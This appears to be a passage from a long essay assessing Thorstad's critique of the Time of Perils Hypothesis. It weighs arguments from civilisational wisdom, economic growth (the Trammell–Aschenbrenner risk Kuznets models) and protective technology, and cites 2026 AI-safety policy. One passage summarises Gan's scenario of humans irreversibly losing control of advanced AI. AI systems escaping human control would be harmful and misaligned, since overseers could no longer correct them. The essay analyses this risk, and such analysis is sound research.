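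In replies to comments on the Forum, Thorstad goes further and argues that the hypothesis is very improbable until someone supplies such an argument. Under the hypothesis, risk was moderate for a long time, rose recently and is still rising, but will soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. Thorstad suggests that without a reason to expect the drop, most people would give the hypothesis less than a one-in-a-million chance, and perhaps less than one in a billion.

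One commenter objected that the alternatives to a sharp fall in risk are surprising too. Risk was low for most of human history, and pessimists agree that it is high now. It could now either stay high or come down again, and the commenter saw no reason to think that staying high is much more likely. When an infection or a gunshot raises a person's risk of death from one in 10,000 to one in five, the risk usually returns to normal if the person survives, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-five chance of death in period after period.

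Unlike a bullet that misses, however, a technology remains available once somebody has invented it. Another commenter listed several patterns in which present conditions would persist, including a steady upward trend, a slow oscillation and rare sudden jumps. The first commenter accepted that overlooking oscillation had been a mistake, but still denied that anyone could reach odds of a million to one without looking at the technologies themselves. The first commenter seems right about the odds. The shape of the curve gives some reason to doubt a deep and permanent fall, but not enough to justify extreme odds, because future risk depends on how many dangerous technologies remain to be discovered and how well people can defend against them.

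Another reply is that survival is evidence of safety, so a sensible observer should lower their estimate of the risk the longer humanity survives. Nobody knows the true level of risk, but a civilisation that has lasted eighty centuries probably never faced a 20% risk per century. One commenter compared this to a sports team expected to win 30% of its games. If the team wins more than half, it was probably better than people thought rather than lucky.

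The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that risk itself falls, as the model requires. Suppose risk is either 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century, with equal probability. The average risk today is about 10%. After ten centuries of survival, an observer should be 90% confident of living in the safer world and would put the risk at about 2%. But risk has not fallen in either world, and in each of them a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v, as in the Simple Model. Someone who multiplied today's average risk reduction by the average value of the future would get about 5v, which is fifty times too high because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. The cut is worth more than 0.1v only if high risk is followed by low risk in the same world.

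Large reductions in risk are possible. As another commenter noted, engineers routinely cut the failure rates of aircraft and computers by factors of thousands. But they do it by studying failures and trying again, which would be impossible after human extinction. Something else would have to reduce the risk, and the main arguments for the hypothesis each propose a different candidate: wisdom, wealth, protective technology, space settlement and advanced AI.

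### Three tests

The model gives three tests for each of them.

If existential risk is 20% a century, safety has to arrive within a few centuries to keep most of its potential value, and Thorstad puts the outer limit at ten to twenty centuries. A lower risk during the time of perils allows more time. At 2% a century, humanity would still have a two-in-three chance of surviving twenty centuries.

Risk has to fall by a factor of about 2,000 to go from 20% to 0.01% a century. Even a mechanism that divides the risk by twenty leaves the cut worth less than two centuries. The mechanism also has to reduce the dangers that make up most of the risk. On Ord's estimates, those are AI and engineered pandemics, so removing all the risk from asteroids and volcanoes would barely change the total.

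Whatever brings the risk down has to keep it down for thousands of centuries, including against weapons and accidents that nobody has yet imagined. No human institution has lasted a hundred centuries, so anyone whose argument relies on institutions has to explain why future ones would last so much longer, or why safety would no longer depend on them.

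## First argument: humanity will grow wiser

Sagan thought the danger came less from technology itself than from people who had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". *High risk, low reward* quotes his warning in *Pale Blue Dot* that if we go on accumulating power and not wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". If the danger comes from a gap between power and wisdom, it should end once wisdom catches up.

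Sagan didn't explain what this wisdom would consist of. Bostrom was a little more specific in 2014. He described an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks and remote probabilities. Thorstad replies that such trends are moderate and familiar, and could hardly cut risk as much as the hypothesis requires. Bostrom may well agree, since even his imagined optimist doesn't claim that greater sanity alone would make humanity safe.

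In Ord's version, humanity is like an adolescent whose power is growing faster than its self-control. Humanity could mature by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion and unity. This doesn't require individuals to improve, because a group can have properties that its members lack. Humanity might become more patient, for example, even if the average person did not.

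The futures researcher Anders Sandberg defends this idea in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025). Science, for example, gradually removes errors through its procedures, even though individual scientists are biased and fallible. Civilisation became greener in a similar way, when scientists noticed environmental damage, activists publicised it and governments responded with laws and treaties. A patient civilisation would likewise have institutions that restrain short-term impulses and start projects whose benefits come only in the distant future.

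It is less clear whether humanity is enough of an agent to have virtues. Ord concedes, in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cooperation* (2020), that "humanity is not a coherent agent". Sandberg thinks existing institutions allow humanity to reflect but give it too little control over what it does, because sovereign states answer to no higher authority. Ord's analogy therefore describes something humanity might become. It is also optimistic, because most adolescents grow up more or less on schedule, and nobody has identified a process that makes civilisations do the same.

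### What the argument needs

Thorstad's first complaint is that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should increase dramatically or how the increase would bring risk down. Filling in those gaps gives an argument with four premises:

1. Most existential risk comes from the choices of governments, companies and other groups that endanger everyone for their own advantage.
2. New institutions could change those choices even if human nature stays the same. International bodies with powers of inspection and enforcement would make states act in the interests of all, and bodies representing future generations would make them take later centuries into account.
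3. Humanity will build these institutions within a few centuries, probably after warnings and near misses.
4. The institutions will then go on controlling new dangers for as long as new dangers arise.

An international authority of this kind might license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, inspect AI developers and stop projects it judged too risky. The first premise is fairly easy to accept, because Ord attributes most of the risk to AI and engineered pandemics, and both depend on what people build and how carefully. The other premises are much more doubtful.

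### Unity and the factor of twenty

A government that cares only about its own citizens counts only their share of the benefit when it spends money on safety. *High risk, low reward* uses this to estimate what unity could achieve. Thorstad writes that many countries have at least 5% of the world's population, and at least two have more than 15%. Unifying such countries into a single actor would multiply the number of people it acts for by at most twenty, so reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. Going from 20% to 0.01% requires a factor of two thousand. (Only India and China actually exceed 5%. The United States has about 4%, which gives a factor of about 24 and hardly affects the argument.)

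If safety becomes twenty times as important, how far risk falls depends on how much extra spending reduces it. Suppose each extra billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A government will keep spending until the next billion is no longer worth it, so one with twenty times as much at stake will stop at a twentieth of the risk. If risk instead only halves each time total spending doubles, the same increase in stakes reduces risk by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of twenty. Thorstad's figure is accurate on the first assumption and generous on the second.

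But some precautions are all or nothing. If a global defence against new pathogens costs a tenth of what it is worth to the world, a country with 5% of the world's people has no reason to build it alone. A world authority would build it, and risk could then fall by far more than a factor of twenty.

The figure of twenty also applies only to large countries. One careless laboratory could start a pandemic that kills people everywhere, so safety may depend on the least careful country. A country of eight million has about a thousandth of the world's population, so a world authority would have about a thousand times its stake in preventing such an accident. Thorstad grants, in discussing economic growth, that safety is a global public good that countries undersupply because each would rather leave the work to others. The unity calculation accounts for some of this free-riding, since it assumes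 that a country ignores benefits to foreigners. But it leaves out small countries, and it ignores the possibility that each large country will hold back in the hope that another will act.

Arms races are a more serious omission. States build nuclear arsenals, and may rush AI development, because they fear their rivals. A united humanity would have no such motive, so some of the risk would disappear even if people valued safety no more than before. The table assumes that risk is 20% a century for two centuries, after which unity removes all the risk due to rivalry and divides the rest by twenty.

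| Share of risk due to rivalry | Risk per century after unification | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.6v |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3.2v |
| 90% | 0.1% | 16v |
| 99% | 0.01% | 160v |

So twenty is not an upper limit, but Thorstad's conclusion largely holds. Under these assumptions, unity would reduce risk to 0.01% only if rivalry caused 99% of it. That is hard to believe, because terrorists could still engineer a pathogen, and a single, unhurried world project could still lose control of an AI system. A fortyfold reduction seems possible and would be a great achievement, but the 10% cut would then be worth only about three centuries of human life.

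### Patience and the voters

Short election cycles reward politicians for quick results, and people who don't yet exist can't vote. Some governments have tried to correct this with commissioners or citizens' assemblies that represent future generations. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that such reforms can make politics more patient and that many have increased the emphasis on climate risk. But he doubts that they could lead a largely impatient population to make great sacrifices for the far future, and he thinks voters might reject any system of government much more patient than they are.

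Thorstad doesn't estimate how much patience could achieve, but the models in the previous sections allow an estimate. A government that counts only the present century values survival at v. If risk will stay at 20%, a government that counts all later centuries equally values survival at 5v, so perfect patience makes safety only five times as important. If risk will be 0.01% from the next century onwards, the same government values survival at 10,000v. Patience could therefore be a far stronger motive than unity, but only for a government that trusts its successors to keep the risk low.

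The objection about voters is weaker while risk is high. At 20% a century, someone with forty years left to live has about an 8.5% chance of seeing humanity end within that time. Such a person should support a good deal of precaution out of self-interest alone, and rising wealth may increase the willingness to pay for it. At 0.01% a century, the chance is one in 25,000, and self-interest gives little reason to pay for any further reduction. Making the last reductions in risk and keeping it low afterwards would depend on concern for future people. Sandberg notes that this kind of patience can leave living people worse off.

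Voters tolerate some institutions that are more patient than they are, such as independent central banks. But most voters live to see the benefits of a central bank's work, and they will not live to see the benefits of safety in the year 5000.

### The record of restraint

Sandberg cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as cases in which coordination achieved global change. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has been very successful. Every member of the United Nations ratified it, and countries have stopped making nearly all of the chemicals it covers. But few companies made chlorofluorocarbons, no army depended on them, and substitutes were affordable.

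The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a harder task and has had more mixed results. Most countries have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, but India and Pakistan never joined and both tested weapons. Any member may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and first tested a weapon in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most discouraging case, because engineered pathogens are a large part of the present risk. It bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

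AI is a newer test. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine states and nine companies, including the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

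The developers who signed commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. They recognise the value of "exploring whether" a joint mechanism for handling serious incidents would help, but do not commit to creating one. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

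UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urging states to develop a common framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The wisdom argument needs this sort of institution, but so far it is only a nonbinding appeal. The United States, one of the states that matter most, had already refused. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). AI executives did sign an agreement with Trump that month, but The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

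Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes something closer to enforceable restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI systems could be used to improve themselves, and pace the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but the proposal is not law and doesn't bind its competitors. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

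Amodei opposes a pause in AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The unity calculation leaves out this kind of rivalry, which limits how much restraint even an advocate of slowing down will propose.

None of this rules out a world authority within two or three centuries, since institutions sometimes appear quickly. Sandberg gives the example of the Bretton Woods system, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It came out of a single meeting in 1944, and chance played a fair part. A world authority might therefore appear soon enough for the wisdom argument to work, but the role of chance makes it hard to predict that the right institution will appear.

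### Whether wisdom would last

Political attention to AI risk has already faded once and come back. The first of the international AI summits, held in Britain in November 2023, focused on safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that by the Paris summit of February 2025, the focus had moved to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that speakers there told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and that presentations on security threats took place in hotels around the city. Attention had returned 21 months later, when Macron, who had hosted the Paris summit, hosted the signing of the Paris Call.

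Treaties and institutions can outlast such swings, but the time of perils model requires them to last extraordinarily long. A world authority with a 1% chance of permanent collapse in each century would last about a hundred centuries on average. If safety lasted only that long, the 10% cut would be worth about 1.7v instead of 160v. Even if humanity always rebuilt the authority after two dangerous centuries, the cut would be worth only about 4.4v. For the cut to be worth at least half of the 160v, the chance of permanent collapse could be no more than about 0.01% a century.

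An authority might last that long if nobody could overthrow it. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with enough central control to act as one agent. Sandberg warns that a singleton could be good at reducing risk and still be "profoundly unvirtuous". If it were also permanent, its faults would be permanent too, and a tyranny that nobody could end would itself be an existential catastrophe. Later generations therefore need to be able to correct or replace the authority, but that same power would allow them to abolish it or let it decay. Sagan and Ord offer no way of making an institution permanent without this danger, and agreements enforced by AI would face the same problem.

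## Second argument: richer societies will pay for safety

The argument from wealth requires fewer assumptions than the argument from wisdom, which depends on institutions that nobody has built yet. People who struggle to feed themselves will accept dangerous work, but once they are comfortable, they will pay extra for a safer car. If whole societies behave like this, economic growth should eventually make them unwilling to run large risks of extinction, even if they grow no wiser and care no more about the distant future than they do now.

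### From pollution to extinction

Economists call a similar pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, an upside-down U that relates income per head to environmental damage. A poor country pollutes more as it industrialises, but past some level of income it starts to clean up faster than it pollutes. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, so they sacrifice less by giving some up. They also have more to lose if they ruin their surroundings.

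The evidence for the curve is strongest for local pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, where the people who pay for cleaner air also breathe it. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, and emissions rose for decades as the world grew richer. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that the pressure to clean up may prevent the most extreme warming, of 10 to 20°C, but notes wide agreement that it will act too slowly to prevent serious harm. Existential risk resembles carbon dioxide in that one country's precautions protect everybody.

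Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020, in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article in Works in Progress, explains the argument for general readers. Humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but still too poor to care enough about safety. Halting growth would keep it at that level of risk, while further growth would raise the risk for a time and then lower it.

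In the 2020 model, society divides its workers and scientists between a sector that produces consumption goods, C, and one that produces safety, H. The hazard rate is proportional to C^a/H^b, where a and b measure how strongly each kind of output affects risk. If both sectors grow at the same pace and a is larger than b, risk rises. Society can reduce it by gradually moving nearly everyone from the consumption sector to the safety sector. Aschenbrenner proves that this is the best policy if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough and a isn't much larger than b. Risk then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of lasting for billions of years. If a is much larger than b and new discoveries quickly become harder to make, catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

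### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the Time of Perils Hypothesis, but doubts that consumption drives most existential risk. Consumption drives climate change because people burn fuel to produce what they consume. But the dangers that worry pessimists most, AI and engineered pathogens, grow with technological knowledge. Replacing consumption with technology in the hazard formula would be more than a small change, because technology is an input to both sectors and Aschenbrenner's proofs concern their outputs.

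Thorstad also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. An asteroid impact in the Cretaceous period killed every land mammal weighing more than five kilograms, and a similar one might kill all of humanity. With present technology, extra labour can't prevent this. People could stockpile food, but full safety would require a way to deflect large asteroids. Ord, though a pessimist, thinks that developing deflection technology would be a mistake, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Mining companies and armies would have uses for it, and the risk of misuse probably exceeds the risk it would remove.

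The asteroid case is unusual, however, because natural extinction risk is so small (no more than about 0.01% a century) that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of deflection. If the risk were several per cent, a technology that reduced it could add some danger of its own and still be well worth having. The example does show that safety research can backfire, so more of it does not always help.

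The remaining objection is political. Aschenbrenner derives the fall in risk from an optimal division of resources, but real societies don't divide their resources optimally. Free-riding between countries and short election cycles are obstacles, as they are for the argument from wisdom, and people are bad at thinking about remote dangers. Pessimists complain that the world spends far too little on preventing extinction. Ord estimated such spending at about $100 million in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output.

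### A model in which technology is the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it without defending it. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they replaced the 2020 model with a simpler one that makes technology itself the source of danger. Let A be the level of technology, which they measure by the most that people could consume. A grows at a constant rate g. Society chooses a share x of this maximum to consume, so its actual consumption is

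C = Ax.

It gives up the rest for safety, either by banning dangerous production processes or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology at a given x then doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

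The condition β > α means that progress always lets people choose greater safety. Suppose technology doubles and society spends the entire gain on safety, so that C stays the same and x halves. The better technology doubles the hazard, but halving x cuts it to a quarter, so the hazard ends up at half its old level. If β were smaller than α, risk would rise even if society spent the entire gain on safety, and only a collapse in consumption could stop it. The condition β > 1 means that safety spending has diminishing returns.

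A planner chooses x at every moment to maximise expected well-being, discounting the future at a yearly rate ρ. Well-being from consumption C is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ is 1, so an extra unit of consumption adds C^(−γ). A higher γ means that the benefit of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. When γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the benefit of a further unit by about 65%.

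Consider a planner who wonders whether to give up another 1% of consumption. The sacrifice costs C^(1−γ)/100 in well-being. It lowers the hazard rate by β%, which is worth βδV/100, where V is the value the planner places on the future. The planner should make the sacrifice if the benefit exceeds the cost, and go on until the two are equal:

C^(1−γ) = βδV.

While people are poor, the cost exceeds the benefit even at x = 1, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology at a rate of αg a year. Growth gradually reverses this balance because it raises the hazard, makes the future more valuable and, if γ is above 1, makes giving up 1% of consumption hurt less. Once the benefit exceeds the cost, the planner sacrifices a growing share of potential consumption and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve.

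They acknowledge that the sharp start to safety spending is unrealistic, since the world already spends something on safety while risk may still be rising. They can smooth the transition by changing the hazard formula near x = 1, without affecting the long-run outcome.

### Why permanent survival requires γ above 1

Rearranging the planner's condition gives the hazard that a rich society will tolerate:

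δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

If γ is above 1, well-being can't exceed 1/(γ − 1) however much people consume, so V has a ceiling too. The numerator shrinks as consumption grows. Risk therefore falls towards zero, fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. At a γ of 1.5, the tolerated hazard is proportional to 1/√C, so it halves when consumption quadruples.

If γ is below 1, extra consumption loses its value more slowly as people get richer. The welfare lost by giving up 1% of consumption then grows as fast as the value of the future, so the planner tolerates the same hazard forever. With a γ of 0.5 and the other numbers from the simulation, that hazard is 0.5% a year, or about 39% a century. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is just too slow to keep the cumulative hazard from growing without limit.

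Macroeconomists' estimates of γ are mostly above 1, which is encouraging. But they are based on choices people make at present levels of income, such as how much to work and save, and the model applies the estimates to people thousands or millions of times richer.

The assumption that makes risk fall also limits how valuable later centuries can become. In the simulation, a person today has about two-thirds of the greatest well-being that consumption can provide, so even unlimited wealth would make a century with the same population only about 1.5 times as valuable as ours. Supporters of this argument can't also rely on rising incomes to make the future astronomically valuable. That value has to come from larger populations or from how long humanity survives.

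### How quickly risk falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is year 75. They set γ at 1.5 and both growth and the discount rate at 2% a year. The hazard today is about 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. It peaks around year 100 at nearly 0.18% a year and then declines. From today, humanity's chance of surviving permanently is about 65%.

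These results illustrate the mechanism but are not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters partly to put the peak near year 100, so the simulation is not evidence that the peak is 25 years away.

The long-run rate of decline follows from the two formulas for the hazard. Replacing x with C/A in the first gives δ = δ̄A^(α−β)C^β. The planner's condition makes δ proportional to C^(1−γ) once V has levelled off. Both can hold only if C^(β+γ−1) grows in proportion to A^(β−α), so consumption grows at

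(β − α)g/(β + γ − 1) = 2%/2.5 = 0.8% a year.

The hazard falls by 0.4% a year, which is γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption. At that rate, it takes 173 years to halve.

The table shows how much the outcome depends on γ. It uses the simulation's values of α, β and g, and assumes that risk starts at a peak of 0.18% a year and immediately falls at its long-run rate.

| γ | Yearly fall in risk | Time for risk to halve | Chance of surviving the whole decline |
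|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10% | 728 years | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0.40% | 173 years | 64% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 104 years | 76% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 69 years | 84% |

Even a fall this slow can be enough, because survival depends on the total area under the hazard curve. The simulation's equations imply a risk of about 14% over the next hundred years, 9% over the following hundred, then 6% and 4%. Over all time, the total risk is about the same as three centuries at the first century's level followed by perfect safety. By that measure the perilous period is short, even though risk takes about seven centuries to drop below 1% a century and about eighteen to reach 0.01%.

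If risk follows this path until only a natural risk of 0.01% a century remains, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth roughly 100v, not far below the 160v of the standard example, in which risk drops abruptly after two centuries. Wealth could therefore end the time of perils soon and completely enough to support the astronomical value thesis, provided growth continues.

The growth required is enormous. In the long run, the hazard is proportional to A^(−0.2), so each tenfold drop in risk takes a 100,000-fold improvement in technology. Reducing risk to 1% a century requires nearly a millionfold improvement on today's technology, and reducing it to 0.01% requires about a 10^16-fold improvement. Thorstad's objection to endless growth in value also applies here. If growth stopped a thousand years from now, risk would settle at about 0.3% a century, and the 10% cut would be worth less than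 4v.

People in this future also have to give up more and more of their potential consumption. The share they keep eventually shrinks by 1.2% a year, and by year 400 it is only about 2.5%. They would still be about seventeen times as rich as people today, so the sacrifice isn't absurd, but no democracy has ever given up 97% of its possible income for safety.

### Why faster growth can reduce total risk

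If the hazard depends on the level of technology, faster progress lowers the total risk, though the yearly risk may rise sooner. Society passes through each level of technology once, and the risk it runs at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time it spends there. Faster progress shortens that time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a sudden ten-year leap in technology today. Skipping those ten years removes a risk of about 1.1%, which raises the chance of permanent survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A 10% cut in this century's risk would add about one point in the same simulation. The gain depends on keeping the new level of technology. A boom that soon reversed would raise total risk if it came before the peak, because people would face more dangerous technology for a while and then still have to pass through the skipped levels.

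In this model, permanent stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe because the hazard stays above zero forever, although this may take a very long time if technology stops at a safe enough level. Slow growth can also lead to catastrophe. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, then at the simulation's values it would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving permanently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might drop, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in war.

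The result applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that by year t they have divided the danger from technology by (1 + t)². If the danger before this reduction grows more slowly than t, total risk is finite. If an acceleration makes it grow faster than t, total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this example themselves, and accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

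*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether science does more good than harm when it creates new dangers, draws a more cautious lesson from the earlier models. It finds their prediction that societies increasingly favour safety over growth consistent with the data. From this it concludes that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, other things being equal. This is compatible with the view that growth reduces total risk, since spending the same money directly on safety could reduce it more.

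### Risk from discovery itself

Everything so far concerns state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk, which comes from developing new technology, by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress, Ȧ:

δ = δ̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

The exponent ζ determines whether it is more dangerous to run experiments at the same time or one after another. Without a safety policy, faster experimentation raises the total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1. If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on the total, as in the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones analysed in 2016. When discovery is the only source of risk, stopping altogether is safest because it avoids the risk from later experiments. In Jones's model, a society with γ above 1 eventually stops.

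With an optimal safety policy, faster progress can prompt greater caution. Once society has started making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 at the simulation's values. Before then, the threshold is still 1, and the simulation places the present in this earlier period.

Even in a richer society, how much safety spending reduces risk depends on whether one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects against every laboratory at once, and it costs no more when more experiments run at the same time. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared measures.

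By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner had changed the emphasis of their paper. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or speed is itself dangerous. In the new one, they ask which growth rate minimises total risk, and answer that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Until growth reaches that rate, speeding it up can bring both more consumption and less risk, but beyond it the two goals conflict. They reason that if the danger of experimenting rises more than proportionally with speed, growth can be too fast for safety, but the safest rate is still above zero whenever existing technology poses any risk (new text quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business newsletter's 2026 commentary).

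Suppose transition risk per year grows with the square of the speed of progress, while state risk per year doesn't depend on speed. For each step forward in technology, going faster reduces the state risk and increases the transition risk, and the total is lowest when the two are equal. The safest speed is half the present one if transition risk is now four times as large as state risk, and double if state risk is four times as large as transition risk. If Ord is right that most of the danger comes from AI that doesn't yet exist, transition risk is probably larger, and the safest speed may well be lower than today's.

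2PM nevertheless concludes that pausing merely prolongs humanity's exposure to danger. That follows for a permanent halt to all progress, but not for a temporary pause in one technology while people work on making it safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models such a pause for an AI company. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, so delay helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make later systems safer. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A company can reduce this chance to 8% by first devoting its computing power to safety research, with a total delay of no more than a year.

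Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 8% assumes that safety research is at least moderately productive, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The scenario still shows the main limitation of the growth argument, which is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model treats the level of technology as a single number and so can't represent a choice between learning to build a dangerous system and learning to control it.

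### What remains of Thorstad's objections

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. The new model does overcome the objection about consumption. In it, technology raises the hazard directly, and would raise it forever if nobody responded, yet risk still falls under an optimal policy.

The asteroid objection now takes a different form, because society can refrain from using a dangerous technology instead of having to invent a new safety technology. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β > α, which guarantees that enough sacrifice will always overcome the danger of new technology. They assume this because catastrophe would otherwise be inevitable. Nobody has measured α or β. The long-run results also depend on how the hazard behaves when x is close to zero, meaning that society gives up almost everything it could consume. If some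 danger remains however much people spend, perhaps because a small group can always build a weapon in secret, risk will stop falling at that level. A remaining risk of 1% a century would be enough to defeat the astronomical value thesis.

The objection about politics is the most serious of the three, but the new model partly answers it. Risk falls in the simulation even though the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so that well-being a century from now counts for about an eighth as much as well-being today, and well-being in a thousand years for practically nothing. The argument therefore doesn't depend on voters caring about the distant future. Making people proportionally richer even has much the same effect on safety policy as making them proportionally more patient.

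The model's result depends on countries acting together. In a world of twenty equal countries, each might weigh its own sacrifices only against the benefits to its own citizens. Each would then act as if the future were worth a twentieth of its true value, since nineteen-twentieths of the protection it paid for would go to foreigners. On the simulation's equations, risk would keep rising for about 135 years instead of 25 and would peak at about 1.6% a year. It would then decline at the same 0.4% a year as before, but humanity's chance of permanent survival would drop from 65% to about 2%. With four equal blocs instead of twenty countries, the chance would be about 30%.

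Even if existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, it could therefore start to fall too late. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their conclusions, and they cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that present policy is far from optimal even for governments with ordinary discount rates. Growing richer makes each country more willing to pay for safety, but it doesn't stop countries from relying on one another to pay for it.

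### Whether danger makes people less patient

Extinction risk might also weaken the will to prevent extinction. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) note that people discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. Parents can offset their own mortality to some extent by having children who will enjoy what they leave behind, but this doesn't work for extinction, which would kill the children too.

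If the yearly chance of individual death is m and the yearly chance of extinction is M, a purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's well-being by (1 − m)(1 − M). A family that stays the same size and cares equally about all its generations multiplies it by 1 − M, because births make up for deaths. Extinction risk therefore makes people more impatient however much they care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the risk is higher will invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction, and so make extinction more likely.

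Existential risk has a small effect on patience at the levels under discussion. A risk of 20% a century adds about 0.22 percentage points to the yearly discount rate. Growiec and Prettner report that economists typically use rates of around 5% in models of the whole economy, and that the average in experiments on individuals is about 33%. Even for the planner in the simulation, who discounts at only 2%, the extra risk lowers the value of a constant stream of future well-being by about a tenth.

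A greater danger also doesn't necessarily make prevention less attractive. Growiec and Prettner calculate discount rates for a fixed risk and do not model the decision to reduce it. If that planner faces a constant hazard δ, the value of removing a given fraction of it for a short time is proportional to δ/(ρ + δ). Raising the hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% a year nearly doubles this value. The level of risk would make no difference only if ρ were zero, so that extinction was the sole reason to discount, as in the Simple Model.

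Growiec and Prettner allow that people may support a measure, despite the paradox, if they believe it will lower the risk. This exception covers most of the measures anyone would seriously propose. The paradox applies more strongly to precautions that take decades to work, because humanity may not survive long enough to use them. The chance of surviving fifty years is about 90% at a hazard of 0.22% a year, but only 45% at the 1.6% a year that twenty uncooperative countries might reach.

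## Third argument: protective technology will overtake dangerous technology

The argument from wealth assumes that people can always buy more safety if they give up enough for it, but it doesn't say what they would buy. Carl Shulman went some way towards filling the gap in a comment on the EA Forum. It gives seven reasons why the rate of catastrophe should approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives:

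1. Wealth and technology will protect people from all natural disasters.
2. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation, in use everywhere, will make civilisation immune to biological threats.
3. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter.
4. Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
5. Settlements in space will survive disasters that strike only one place.
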